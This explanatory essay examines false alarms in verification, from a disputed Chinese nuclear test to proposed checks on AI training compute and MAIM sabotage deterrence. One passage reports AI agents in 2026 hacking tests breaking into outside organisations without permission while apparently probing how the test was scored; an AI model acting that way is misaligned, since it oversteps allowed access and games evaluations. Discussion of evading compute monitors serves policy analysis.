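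The published coordinates of the two events are about 60 kilometres apart, so a single explosion could not have caused both unless the locations are badly wrong, which is quite possible for events this small. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological foundation, also found a signal from the region of Lop Nur, China's old test site, but could not locate it precisely. The signal's compression waves were strong compared with its shear waves, as expected from an explosion and the opposite of the pattern that cleared Russia of the Kara Sea charge in 1997. However, NORSAR warned that earthquakes can also look like this when only one good station has recorded them, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

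Even if the event was definitely an explosion, it might not have been nuclear. The seismologist Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's recordings for the three days around that date. He used waveform cross-correlation, in which a computer looks for stretches of recording that match the signal of a known earlier event nearby. The method can find signals about ten times weaker than routine processing does. In an area about 750 kilometres across that includes Lop Nur, Kitov found 30 candidate events for those days, while the official bulletin listed one.

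Twenty of the 30 candidates fell between 6:00 and 15:00 GMT, and Kitov inferred that most came from open-pit mining and other industry. The alleged test falls within the same hours. Kitov located most of the candidates in places with a history of such activity, and he stressed that analysts still had to review them. His search neither identified nor excluded a nuclear test, but it established that small signals are common in the region, at about ten a day.

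The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how the Americans arrived at the date. Suppose that a signal like this one turns up by chance near the test site on one day in a hundred. If an intercepted message had already pointed to 22 June, a signal on that day would be up to a hundred times more likely if China had tested than if it had not. But if analysts had picked the date by searching five years of recordings for suspicious signals, they would expect to find about 18 such days even if China had tested nothing. DiNanno's claim to know why the army hid its tests suggests that the government has some other source, but he did not describe one.

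*Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, found nothing in satellite photographs that supported or disproved the charge. It also reports a magnitude 4.1 seismic event about an hour and twenty minutes after the alleged test, but some 200 kilometres away. Kitov lists what is evidently the same event and considers it too strong to mistake for a hidden test.

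### How decoupling would work

When a bomb explodes in contact with rock, it melts and crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong seismic wave. If the bomb hangs in the middle of a large enough cavity, the gas spreads out before it reaches the walls. The pressure is then low enough that the rock springs back without breaking, and the wave is much weaker. The cavity's volume must grow in proportion to the yield. Kitov gives a radius of about 20 metres for one kiloton, so a 200-ton test would need a radius of about 12 metres.

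According to the 2012 National Academies report, which the Arms Control Association cites, decoupling cut the apparent yield by a factor of 70 in a salt dome, the best case on record. The report gives an expected factor of only 20 to 40 in hard rock, and China's tests at Lop Nur were in granite and other rock. Kitov adds that experiments with chemical explosives in long cavities like tunnels gave a factor of 5 to 10.

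These factors give a rough idea of the yield that a magnitude of 2.75 could represent. For an explosion without decoupling, the published formula for the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk gives about 5 tons, but this is extrapolated far below the explosions used to fit the formula. The yields that Richards and Kim quoted for small events near Novaya Zemlya imply about 25 tons. The table applies the decoupling factors to both estimates.

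| How the tester set off the explosion | Reduction in apparent yield | True yield, starting from 5 tons | True yield, starting from 25 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| In contact with rock | None | 5 tons | 25 tons |
| In a tunnel | 5 to 10 times | 25–50 tons | 125–250 tons |
| In a large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 times | 100–200 tons | 500–1,000 tons |
| In a large cavity in salt | 70 times | 350 tons | 1,750 tons |

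The American charge is thus physically possible. A test of a few hundred tons could have made this signal, but so could a quarry blast of several tons. This wide range also makes it uncertain how useful a test would have been to China. The National Academies thought that explosions below 100 tons were useful mainly for safety tests and simple low-yield devices, while those between 100 tons and a kiloton could help a state improve its implosion designs. China may want the data. OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) notes that China conducted only 45 tests before the moratorium on testing began, about half of them in the atmosphere. The United States conducted more than a thousand.

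Decoupling is also hard to do in secret. A tester cannot be sure in advance how much the cavity will muffle the explosion, and has to dig out and dispose of thousands of cubic metres of rock. Kitov points out that radioactive gas may seep through cracks in hard rock and reveal a test that seismometers missed. Thick salt would hold the gas better.

### Denials, a tunnel experiment and talk of visits

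China called the charge groundless. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, said the United States was fabricating a pretext for its own nuclear tests and urged it to keep to the moratorium. The timing gives his claim some support. In October 2025, more than three months before his officials made the charge, Trump had ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. DiNanno mentioned this order immediately before he accused China. An article in the Jewish World Review described the alleged test as a catalyst for Trump's push to resume testing.

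A government that wanted to test would publicize a real Chinese violation as eagerly as an invented one, so the motive does not show whether the charge is true. But such a government would have less reason to mention the doubts, and neither DiNanno nor Yeaw had to persuade sceptical colleagues in public. According to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), an analysis by the Polish institute PISM, no other government or intelligence service had confirmed the accusation by mid-February. In the INF dispute, too, allies did not confirm the charge until years after it was first made.

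On 30 September 2026 the US nuclear weapons agency set off chemical explosives underground to learn how to detect low-yield nuclear tests better, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the charge against China. The experiment should reduce the uncertainty about tunnels, which is large enough to change the estimated yield tenfold. But seismic waves may travel differently through American rock than through the rock at Lop Nur, and overlooking such a difference once made Soviet tests look too big. Better instruments also cannot provide new recordings of the events of 2020.

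On-site inspections could do more, but the test ban treaty provides for them only once it enters into force, and nine more states, including China and the United States, must ratify it first. The United States cannot use such inspections to test its accusation, partly because the Senate rejected the treaty in 1999.

The two governments have discussed reciprocal visits to nuclear sites as a substitute. Chinese officials first raised the idea in 2026, according to a source in Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, a CNN report from early October. The informal talks covered the American weapons laboratories and their Chinese equivalents, and the source said the United States would also be open to discussing visits to test sites. On 19 November, Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but announced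 no new arms control agreement, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Leaves China After Summit Pledges Nuclear-Risk Dialogue* (2026).

A tour of laboratories would build some trust but could not show what happened on 22 June 2020. A visit to Lop Nur might still do so six years later. A nuclear explosion leaves caesium-137, which takes 30 years to lose half its radioactivity, and plutonium, which lasts far longer, while a quarry blast leaves neither. But the visitors would have to sample the right cavity. The possible locations are 60 kilometres apart, and the same hills contain tunnels from earlier tests, so China could show them a clean cavity without disproving the accusation. The United States would first have to say where it thinks the explosion took place, and why.

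## How false alarms could arise under limits on AI development

No binding treaty limits the development of AI. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on its risks and benefits, with the next meeting due by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to the official statements in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). On 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this promise. An unwritten promise could cause a false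 alarm because each side may remember different terms.

Trump says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so a treaty limiting it is not close to being agreed. Researchers have nevertheless drafted several such treaties and worked out how states might check each other's compliance.

### What the proposals would limit

Developers train an AI model by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips. They measure the total, called training compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP). Using the finished model, for instance to answer questions, is called inference and also takes chips and electricity.

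*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying limits on AI. Four of them set compute thresholds. The strictest would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the two loosest would forbid them above 10²⁷, a thousand times more. Some would also cap the computing speed of a data centre, and most would register the locations of AI chips. From October 2023 to January 2025, the United States had a milder domestic rule requiring developers to report runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

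Most of this research focuses more on how cheating might escape detection than on how an honest state might be wrongly flagged. Many of the false alarms described here are therefore inferences from how the methods work.

### Chip accounts that do not balance

A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could in principle follow each chip from the factory to a data centre. Scher and Thiergart think this would be more reliable than searching for secret data centres (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024).

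Today's public accounts of who owns the world's AI chips have large gaps. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of small and unknown owners. These gaps reflect outsiders' limited knowledge and are not evidence that anyone is hiding chips.

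Under a treaty, each state would begin by declaring its chips, and an honest state could easily get the number wrong. Firms throw away chips that fail, resell others, and leave some in warehouses. A company might have bought smuggled chips and hidden them from its government. An error in the first declaration could stay in the accounts for years, as Iraq's miscount of its chemical bombs did.

The same clerical error in a country's chip records would be alarming under a treaty with a low limit on training compute but trivial under one with a high limit. Suppose a country has 1.12 million chips, each equivalent to an Nvidia H100, and cannot account for 1 percent of them, or 11,200. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training uses 40 percent of that speed, the missing chips could reach the strictest threshold, 10²⁴ FLOP, in under three days. They would need about 26 days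 to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and seven years to reach 10²⁷.

AI chips are separate objects with serial numbers, unlike the plutonium in a reprocessing plant, so good records could match the actual number of chips exactly. But no international system for counting chips exists yet, so nobody knows how often one would make errors.

### Satellite pictures and electricity use

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations as the three features that distinguish an AI data centre seen from above. Koopmanschap and Barten report that an automatic classifier found every data centre in its sample that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four smaller ones.

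There seems to be no published figure for how often the classifier mistakes another building for an AI data centre. Cryptocurrency mines are an obvious candidate for this mistake, because they also run day and night and produce a lot of heat. The US government has identified 137 of them in the United States, with an average capacity of about 75 megawatts.

Even correctly identifying a data centre would not show that a state had broken a limit on training. Epoch AI says that after a perfect analysis "we may still be in the dark about who uses it", according to 404 Media's *researchers are hunting america for hidden datacenters*.

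Electricity records could also lead to false alarms because they do not show what a data centre's calculations are for. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests using a data centre's energy consumption to estimate how many calculations it performs, but warns that the result may be too coarse to reveal small violations. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes the power needs of training AI models and running them as comparable, so a country whose companies run a popular chatbot could use as much electricity as one training a forbidden model.

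A search that found nothing would not clear a state either. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might be able to hide a facility with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Someone already convinced of the state's guilt could treat the lack of evidence as proof of good concealment, as CIA analysts did with Iraq's supposed mobile laboratories.

### Power meters that look for training

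When a data centre trains an AI model, its power use rises and falls about once a second, as thousands of chips calculate in step and then exchange results. Inference usually lacks this rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector that finds the rhythm in readings from a meter on the data centre's power supply, even when the rhythm drifts.

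A detector for AI training that gave a false alarm in 1 percent of five-minute readings caught at least 96 percent of training by operators who made no effort to hide it. But a day contains 288 such readings, so an honest data centre would set off about three false alarms a day. Combining a whole day's readings cut the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent per day, and the detector still caught at least 87 percent of the training runs that used the best disguise found in the study.

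Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts. If all of them had this meter and all their operators were honest, the daily test would still produce about 120 to 480 false alarms a year.

Kimpson and colleagues tested the detector on simulated data in which the honest data centre was mostly doing inference. They acknowledge that other work with a cycle similar to the one it detects would also set it off. Repeating the test would not correct this mistake, because a lawful program with such a cycle would set off the detector every day, much as the faulty seismic correction inflated every estimate of a Soviet test's yield.

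Lawful training would also trigger the meter, since a run just under the threshold produces the same pattern as one just over it. To tell them apart, the verifier would have to estimate how many chips were used, how fast they ran and for how long. On the earlier assumptions, 10,000 H100s training for 25 days would perform about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the limit were 10²⁵, an overestimate of 20 percent would make this lawful run look like a violation.

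Sensors closer to the chips give more detail. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) measured the power use of a single Nvidia chip ten million times a second and could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 percent accuracy. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already produce, such as temperature and memory use. In their basic test, with no attempt at disguise, they detected 98.9 percent of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of other work.

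The table applies Bayes' rule, as in the opening example, to the published rates.

| Test | Training detected | False alarms | Chance a flag is right if 1 in 100 cases is hidden training | Chance if 1 in 1,000 is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility meter, five minutes (simulated) | 96% | 1% | 49% | 9% |
| Facility meter, one day, disguised training (simulated) | 87% | 0.1% | 90% | 47% |
| Readings from the chip | 98.9% | 3.06% | 25% | 3% |

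A verifier could adjust the chip test to give fewer false alarms, but Rahman and Tajdari expect that a regulator looking for secret training would rather accept more false alarms than miss a run. The US Air Force's advisers on Soviet yields made the same choice in 1977.

Unfamiliar chips would also cause errors. When Rahman and Tajdari trained their classifier on consumer graphics cards and tested it on data-centre chips, its accuracy often fell below 50 percent. All the chips in their study were Nvidia's. A classifier not trained on Chinese-made chips might do as badly on them, and China would then face most of the false alarms. As a partial remedy, MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language account of Scher and Thiergart's report, suggests letting verifiers see samples of a data centre's ordinary work so that they could learn which patterns were innocent.

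*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may come to look more alike to monitors as the technology changes. Developers already improve some models by having them produce many answers and then training them on the best. A state could believe it was complying with a limit on training because it counted only the training step, while another state counted both steps toward the limit.

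### Re-running logged work

In a stronger check, each data centre would keep a log of everything its chips did. Verifiers would pick some entries at random, repeat the calculations on computers that both sides trusted, and compare the results. If the log was accurate and covered nearly all the available chip time, too little time would be left for a forbidden training run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat this as one of six possible layers of verification, but say it still poses unsolved technical problems.

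Even an honest developer may not get exactly the same result when it repeats a calculation. Computers round their sums, so the order of addition can matter. Suppose a computer keeps seven digits. If it adds 0.4 to 1,000,000, it gets 1,000,000, and adding another 0.4 changes nothing. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,000,001. *LLM-42* (2026) attributes much of the variation in language models' answers to this effect. The order of addition can depend on which other requests the chips are handling at the same time. The resulting differences are tiny and usually do not matter, but when two possible next words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses and then all the text that follows.

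*DiFR* (2025) describes a way to check a model's answers despite this variation, by replaying them with the same random numbers. In tests on a single model choosing words in the ordinary way, the method detected subtle errors in the software's setup. An honest company with the wrong settings could therefore look like one that had secretly used a different model. No false alarm rate seems to have been published for re-running large training runs.

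Even a very low error rate could cause frequent false alarms. If one honest log entry in 10,000 failed to match because of a hardware fault, a verifier who checked 10,000 entries a day would have a 63 percent chance each day of finding at least one mismatch. The verifier could ignore small mismatches, but a cheater could then hide small amounts of work among them.

Estimates of how much work the chips could have done are also uncertain. Suppose 100,000 H100s run for a year. Their operator says they averaged 35 percent of their top speed, which is plausible for training, but the verifier thinks 45 percent was achievable. The difference is about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, enough for a very large secret training run. The verifier could not tell from this gap alone whether the operator was cheating or just inefficient, and the same problem arises when plutonium is unaccounted for at a reprocessing plant.

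*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require states to switch off any chips whose use the supervising body cannot verify well enough. This avoids an accusation of cheating, but an honest state could lose the use of its chips because the measurements were poor.

### Informants and refusals

Baker and colleagues also recommend whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and ordinary intelligence work. These could start sooner than the technical methods because they need no new equipment. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective these methods are, and nobody has published a false alarm rate for any of them.

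An honest informant can be wrong. An engineer may know that a cluster is training a model but not know the total compute or whether the supervising body has approved the run. Interviewers might look for inconsistencies between employees' accounts, but honest people often disagree, as when the three Hmong families could not agree on the date of an attack.

Other informants may have reasons to invent a story. Wasil and colleagues propose financial rewards and cite the US financial regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their information brings in. Three people who reported the bank Merrill Lynch shared $83 million. The regulator pays only after it has won a penalty, so a false story earns nothing. An intelligence agency that paid for leads, or a government that gave asylum to AI engineers, would have less protection against invented stories like Curveball's.

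A refusal to cooperate could also count against an innocent state. Baker and colleagues note that other states could presume a violation when a party will not cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. But a government might refuse because inspectors could learn military secrets or steal a model that cost billions of dollars to develop. The presumption would be less likely to lead to false accusations if inspectors could check compliance without seeing the secrets or the model, and much of the technical research aims to make that possible.

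### Judging compute from capability

Foreign governments can test the models that a country's companies release, even without access to a data centre. If a model seems too good to have been developed with the permitted compute, they may conclude that its developer cheated. This inference becomes less reliable every year because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute.

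In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. At that rate, the compute needed falls nearly threefold a year, though the fall could be as little as 1.8-fold or as much as fivefold. The table shows how much compute a developer would need to match a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train when a treaty was signed, if that amount fell threefold or sixfold a year.

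| Years after signing | Cost falls 3 times a year | Cost falls 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

Suppose that the treaty forbids new training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and that two years later a company releases a model as good as one that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train when the treaty began. An observer who assumes that such a model still takes 10²⁶ FLOP will accuse the company of exceeding the limit tenfold. But the compute needed to train an equally good model falls over time, at a rate nobody knows precisely. If it fell sixfold a year, the company used less than a third of what the treaty allowed. If it fell threefold a year, the company went about 11 percent over.

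An observer could allow for average progress in training methods, but a company with unusually good methods would still appear to be cheating. A company can also gain some of a stronger model's ability with much less compute by training its own model on the stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Depending on the treaty's terms, this might be legal.

### The dispute over DeepSeek's chips

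A similar argument broke out in early 2025 over the Chinese company DeepSeek, although no treaty was involved. In December 2024 DeepSeek had released a model, V3, that performed about as well as leading American ones. The company said the final training run had used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for about two months and cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. The H800 was a version of the H100 with slower connections, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. The United States banned its sale to China in October 2023.

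In January 2025, after DeepSeek released a second model, R1, many Americans doubted its account. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which it could not discuss because American rules barred their export to China. He gave no public evidence. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the same generation, but thought most were H800s and H20s, another chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia could have sold these legally at the time.

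In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large numbers of H100s. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated DeepSeek had lawfully acquired H800s. Nvidia had an obvious interest in that answer, and Wang's company had American AI developers as customers. The claim about smuggled H100s remained unproven.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things, since a company can own 50,000 chips and use only 2,048 for one training run. The size of DeepSeek's stock was therefore weak evidence against its account of V3.

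Outsiders could also partly check the compute figure. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of model parameters used for each token (a short piece of text) times the number of tokens. DeepSeek reported 37 billion parameters per token and 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone could confirm the parameter count, because DeepSeek had published the model, but they had to trust the company on the number of tokens.

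The same rule gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, a model of broadly similar ability that Meta had released five months earlier. Estimating DeepSeek's compute from Meta's model would have given a figure more than ten times too high. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would have prohibited Meta's run but allowed DeepSeek's, if DeepSeek's figures were true. Much of the difference came from V3's design, which uses only a small part of the model for each piece of text, so an estimate based on average yearly progress would also have been too high.

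### Accidents by AI agents

In 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, entered outside computer systems without permission. According to OpenAI's August incident report, its agents probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its agents only on 20 July. METR, a group that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. The agents were being tested on hacking and seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had also broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

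Nobody had ordered these attacks, but a victim could not have known that at first. Hypothetically, if a Chinese company's AI agents had entered an American AI laboratory in the same way, American officials would have seen a coordinated attack from Chinese servers. The company might not have known for days that it was responsible, so its first denial would have been sincere but wrong. Officials could have concluded that China was stealing models, sabotaging a rival, or had trained a more capable model than a treaty allowed.

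Stronger evidence might not have corrected them. Logs could show that the attack came from the company's computers, but not whether it was ordered by the state or was an accident. Records of the test and of the agents' instructions would be more useful, but only the company would have them, and it would have to show them to a government that already suspected it. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September could at least carry an early warning that a test had gone wrong.

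## What a mistaken AI accusation could set off, and what would contain it

Suppose an agreement limits training compute, and one government wrongly comes to believe that another has broken it. No government has been in this position, so any account of what would follow is partly guesswork. Earlier disputes over other weapons suggest how the first steps might go, and published proposals about AI describe later steps, in which a state sabotages or attacks its rival's projects.

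### From a query to an attack

| Step after the false alarm | Closest earlier case | Basis for expecting it with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Private query | American officials ask Russia about its banned missile, 2013 | Inference |
| Public charge | Haig's speech on yellow rain, 1981 | Inference |
| Suspension of the agreement | Oil shipments to North Korea stop, 2002 | Inference |
| Renewed racing | American missile programmes speed up after 1957 | Inference |
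| Sabotage | The Stuxnet computer worm damages Iranian centrifuges, about 2010 | Published proposals |
| Armed attack | Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | Published proposals |

A private query gives an honest state its best chance to clear itself, because neither government has yet taken a public position. It could still fail, because a denial is weak evidence and the accused government may not know what its own companies are doing. Officials may also leak the suspicion, as they did with Kumchang-ri.

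Backing down from a public charge is hard, as the Reagan administration found over yellow rain. A government that had wrongly accused another of breaking an AI agreement might instead suspend its own side of it, by letting its companies train above the threshold or turning inspectors away. The accused would probably do the same, and the inspections that might have exposed the mistake would end.

A state that sees its rival training without limits has a strong reason to follow. Once it does, the accusation becomes true, and those who believed it from the start will feel vindicated. This could happen fast, since on the assumptions used earlier, 100,000 H100 chips could pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. By comparison, the United States took years to build the missiles it ordered after 1957.

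Most earlier accusations had far less serious consequences than this. For most of the 1980s, the United States accused the Soviet Union of illegal nuclear tests, but both countries continued to observe the 150-kiloton limit.

### The threat to sabotage rival projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a deterrence system they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. Alexandr Wang is the executive who disputed DeepSeek's account of its chips.

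They start from the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone possessed it might be able to dominate every other state, so they expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems to be heading there. This threat would deter every state from trying. The sabotage would escalate from covert tampering to open cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a regime of this kind may be the default, and adds "model poisoning", or corrupting a model during its development, to the methods of sabotage.

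MAIM does not require a treaty, and a project becomes a target when a rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk. A false alarm is therefore more dangerous than in an ordinary compliance dispute, because the feared loss is so large. Suppose a government thinks a rival's superintelligence would be twenty times as bad for it as the consequences of attacking the rival's data centres. By the accusation rule O'Neill used, it should attack whenever it puts the probability of such a project above 5 percent.

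If one case in a hundred is hidden training, a flag from the chip-reading test described earlier has a 25 percent chance of being correct. Even if all hidden training were dangerous enough to justify an attack, a government that attacked after every flag would hit an innocent project three times out of four.

### The critics and the reply

Several critics say that MAIM would lead states to act on suspicion. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, warn of premature attacks based on poor intelligence about a rival's progress. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM depends on states observing one another's progress, and that this is harder than its supporters admit. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* casts doubt on whether a great power would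 recognise when its rival was nearing the critical threshold.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A missile launch is unmistakable and the other side can trace it, but AI improves gradually, and no single step obviously calls for a response. They also think a threat to attack data centres may not be believed. America's 2018 nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so a Chinese government that sabotaged an American project would risk nuclear war. Fear of retaliation makes hasty attacks less likely. If a government expected an attack to bring it half as much harm as the rival's success would, the threshold in the example above would rise from 5 to 50 percent.

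Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, even if no one had proposed MAIM. They argue that MAIM makes the danger more manageable because it calls on states to agree on a ladder of responses, talk about red lines and let each other verify what they are doing.

They also name a red line, an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AIs designs the next generation of AI without human help. They don't think red lines must be exact, since nobody has tested how much damage to the American power grid would bring a nuclear response. If talking fails, they say, a rival would learn from early acts of sabotage that it had crossed a line.

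The first part of this reply is fair. States attacked suspected weapons programmes long before anyone wrote about MAIM, and the critics offer no guarantee that governments would show more restraint over AI. But Hendrycks and Khoja confirm that projects would be disrupted "whenever a rival perceives them as imminent threats", so a mistaken perception would be enough to trigger disruption. A recursion would also be hard to tell from other work, because it would happen inside a company's computers, and a satellite or power meter would detect only a busy data centre.

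Sabotage is also a poor way to send a message. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can work even if nobody can identify the saboteur. But a company that does not know who sabotaged its training run, or that anyone did, cannot learn which line it crossed. If it identifies the saboteur and was breaking no rule, it will see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

MAIM could also lead states to mistake self-protection for guilt. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival hardens its AI projects against sabotage and dismisses demands for transparency, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. But an innocent state that expects sabotage has good reason to harden its data centres, and a company may do so to protect its models from theft. Analysts made a similar mistake about Iraq when they counted its explanation for the aluminium tubes as a sign of guilt. Refusing transparency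 is better evidence of belligerent intentions, but only if the state could safely open up.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that rivals gain less by attacking it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if covert sabotage and cyberattacks stop working, a state that still wants to stop a rival has only missiles left. Resilience would therefore make attacks rarer but perhaps more violent. That seems worthwhile if most suspicions are false, but not if rivals really are close to superintelligence.

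David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion of AI improving itself might take only days to weeks, too little time for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, which would leave plenty of time to disrupt it. If they are right, there would also be time to ask questions and inspect before sabotaging anything.

### The cost of waiting for proof

A government that demanded near certainty before acting would make few false accusations, but cheats could use the delay to finish their work while they denied the charge, asked for the evidence and offered a partial tour. Russia did much of this over the 9M729 missile, which it deployed while denying the charge.

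Delay could do more harm with AI. A training run may take only weeks, and the finished model is a file that its owner can copy to other computers, so destroying the data centre afterwards would not remove it. Training would also leave nothing like the uranium particles that inspectors found in Iran years after the work, and a cheat could delete the logs. Mauricio Baker's 2023 review, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adds that weak monitoring gives even a reluctant state a reason to cheat, because it expects others to cheat first.

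The review also examines how well monitoring has detected violations of three groups of nuclear treaties: those against the spread of nuclear weapons, those limiting American and Russian weapons, and the test bans. In each group, the strongest system in wide use has had no known major failure, but the weaker systems have failed. The IAEA's standard agreements concentrated on sites that states had declared, and inspectors working under them missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. After Israel bombed a building in Syria, the IAEA took several years to conclude that it had "very likely" been a secret reactor.

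Experts whom Baker cites say this gap exists partly because negotiators had expected national intelligence agencies to find secret sites and report them. After Iraq came close to a bomb, governments drew up the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit almost any location in a state that accepts it.

The record is encouraging but limited. Nobody knows of a state that built a secret plant for making nuclear material while under an Additional Protocol, so the strongest system has had little to detect. Any state that cheated successfully would also be missing from the public record. Most importantly, Baker set out to count missed violations, so the review cannot show how often a strong system would wrongly accuse an honest state.

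The failures it describes happened mostly because inspectors lacked the authority to look, rather than because anyone demanded too much proof. This suggests that requiring little evidence for an inspection, and much more for a punishment or an attack, would partly address the worry about delay. The IAEA already works somewhat like this. When its measurements do not add up, it starts with questions and fresh measurements. If it cannot verify compliance, it may report a state to the Security Council without proof of cheating. In practice, Baker writes, it seems to report states only when it has fairly clear evidence of a serious violation.

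Baker compares the approach to testing pooled samples for a disease and then retesting the people the cheap test flags. In the chip-reading example, a flag meant a 25 percent chance of hidden training. Suppose an inspection then caught 90 percent of hidden training and wrongly condemned 1 percent of honest data centres. A state that failed both tests would be about 97 percent likely to be guilty, provided the two tests' errors were independent. The inspection would still miss one cheat in ten, and the process would take time. In 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether there were undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 states that had both kinds of agreement in force.

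### Bodies that hear a suspicion first

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union created a Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private to discuss doubts about the ABM Treaty and the accompanying limits on missiles. In 1973 the Americans raised concerns about new Soviet silos that might have been for extra missiles. The Soviet side said they were for launch control, and the United States accepted this in 1977 after further talks and a review of its intelligence. The commission did much less to resolve the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, which the United States raised in 1983. The Soviet side insisted for years that the radar was for tracking satellites.

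A similar commission for AI would reduce false alarms but could help a cheater stall. Four years is far too long to settle a question about a training run that takes a month. The commission would need technical staff available within days and a deadline after which any unanswered question would lead to an inspection.

A technical body independent of the accuser could do more to settle the facts. Baker suggests that national agencies, with their secret methods and obvious loyalties, may be unable to convince other countries even when they are right. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a proposal by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari from a research event held by Uppsala University in April 2026, makes a similar case for a neutral secretariat. It examines 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. Multilateral treaties relied on an institution's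 inspectors 47 percent of the time, and bilateral treaties only 5 percent of the time.

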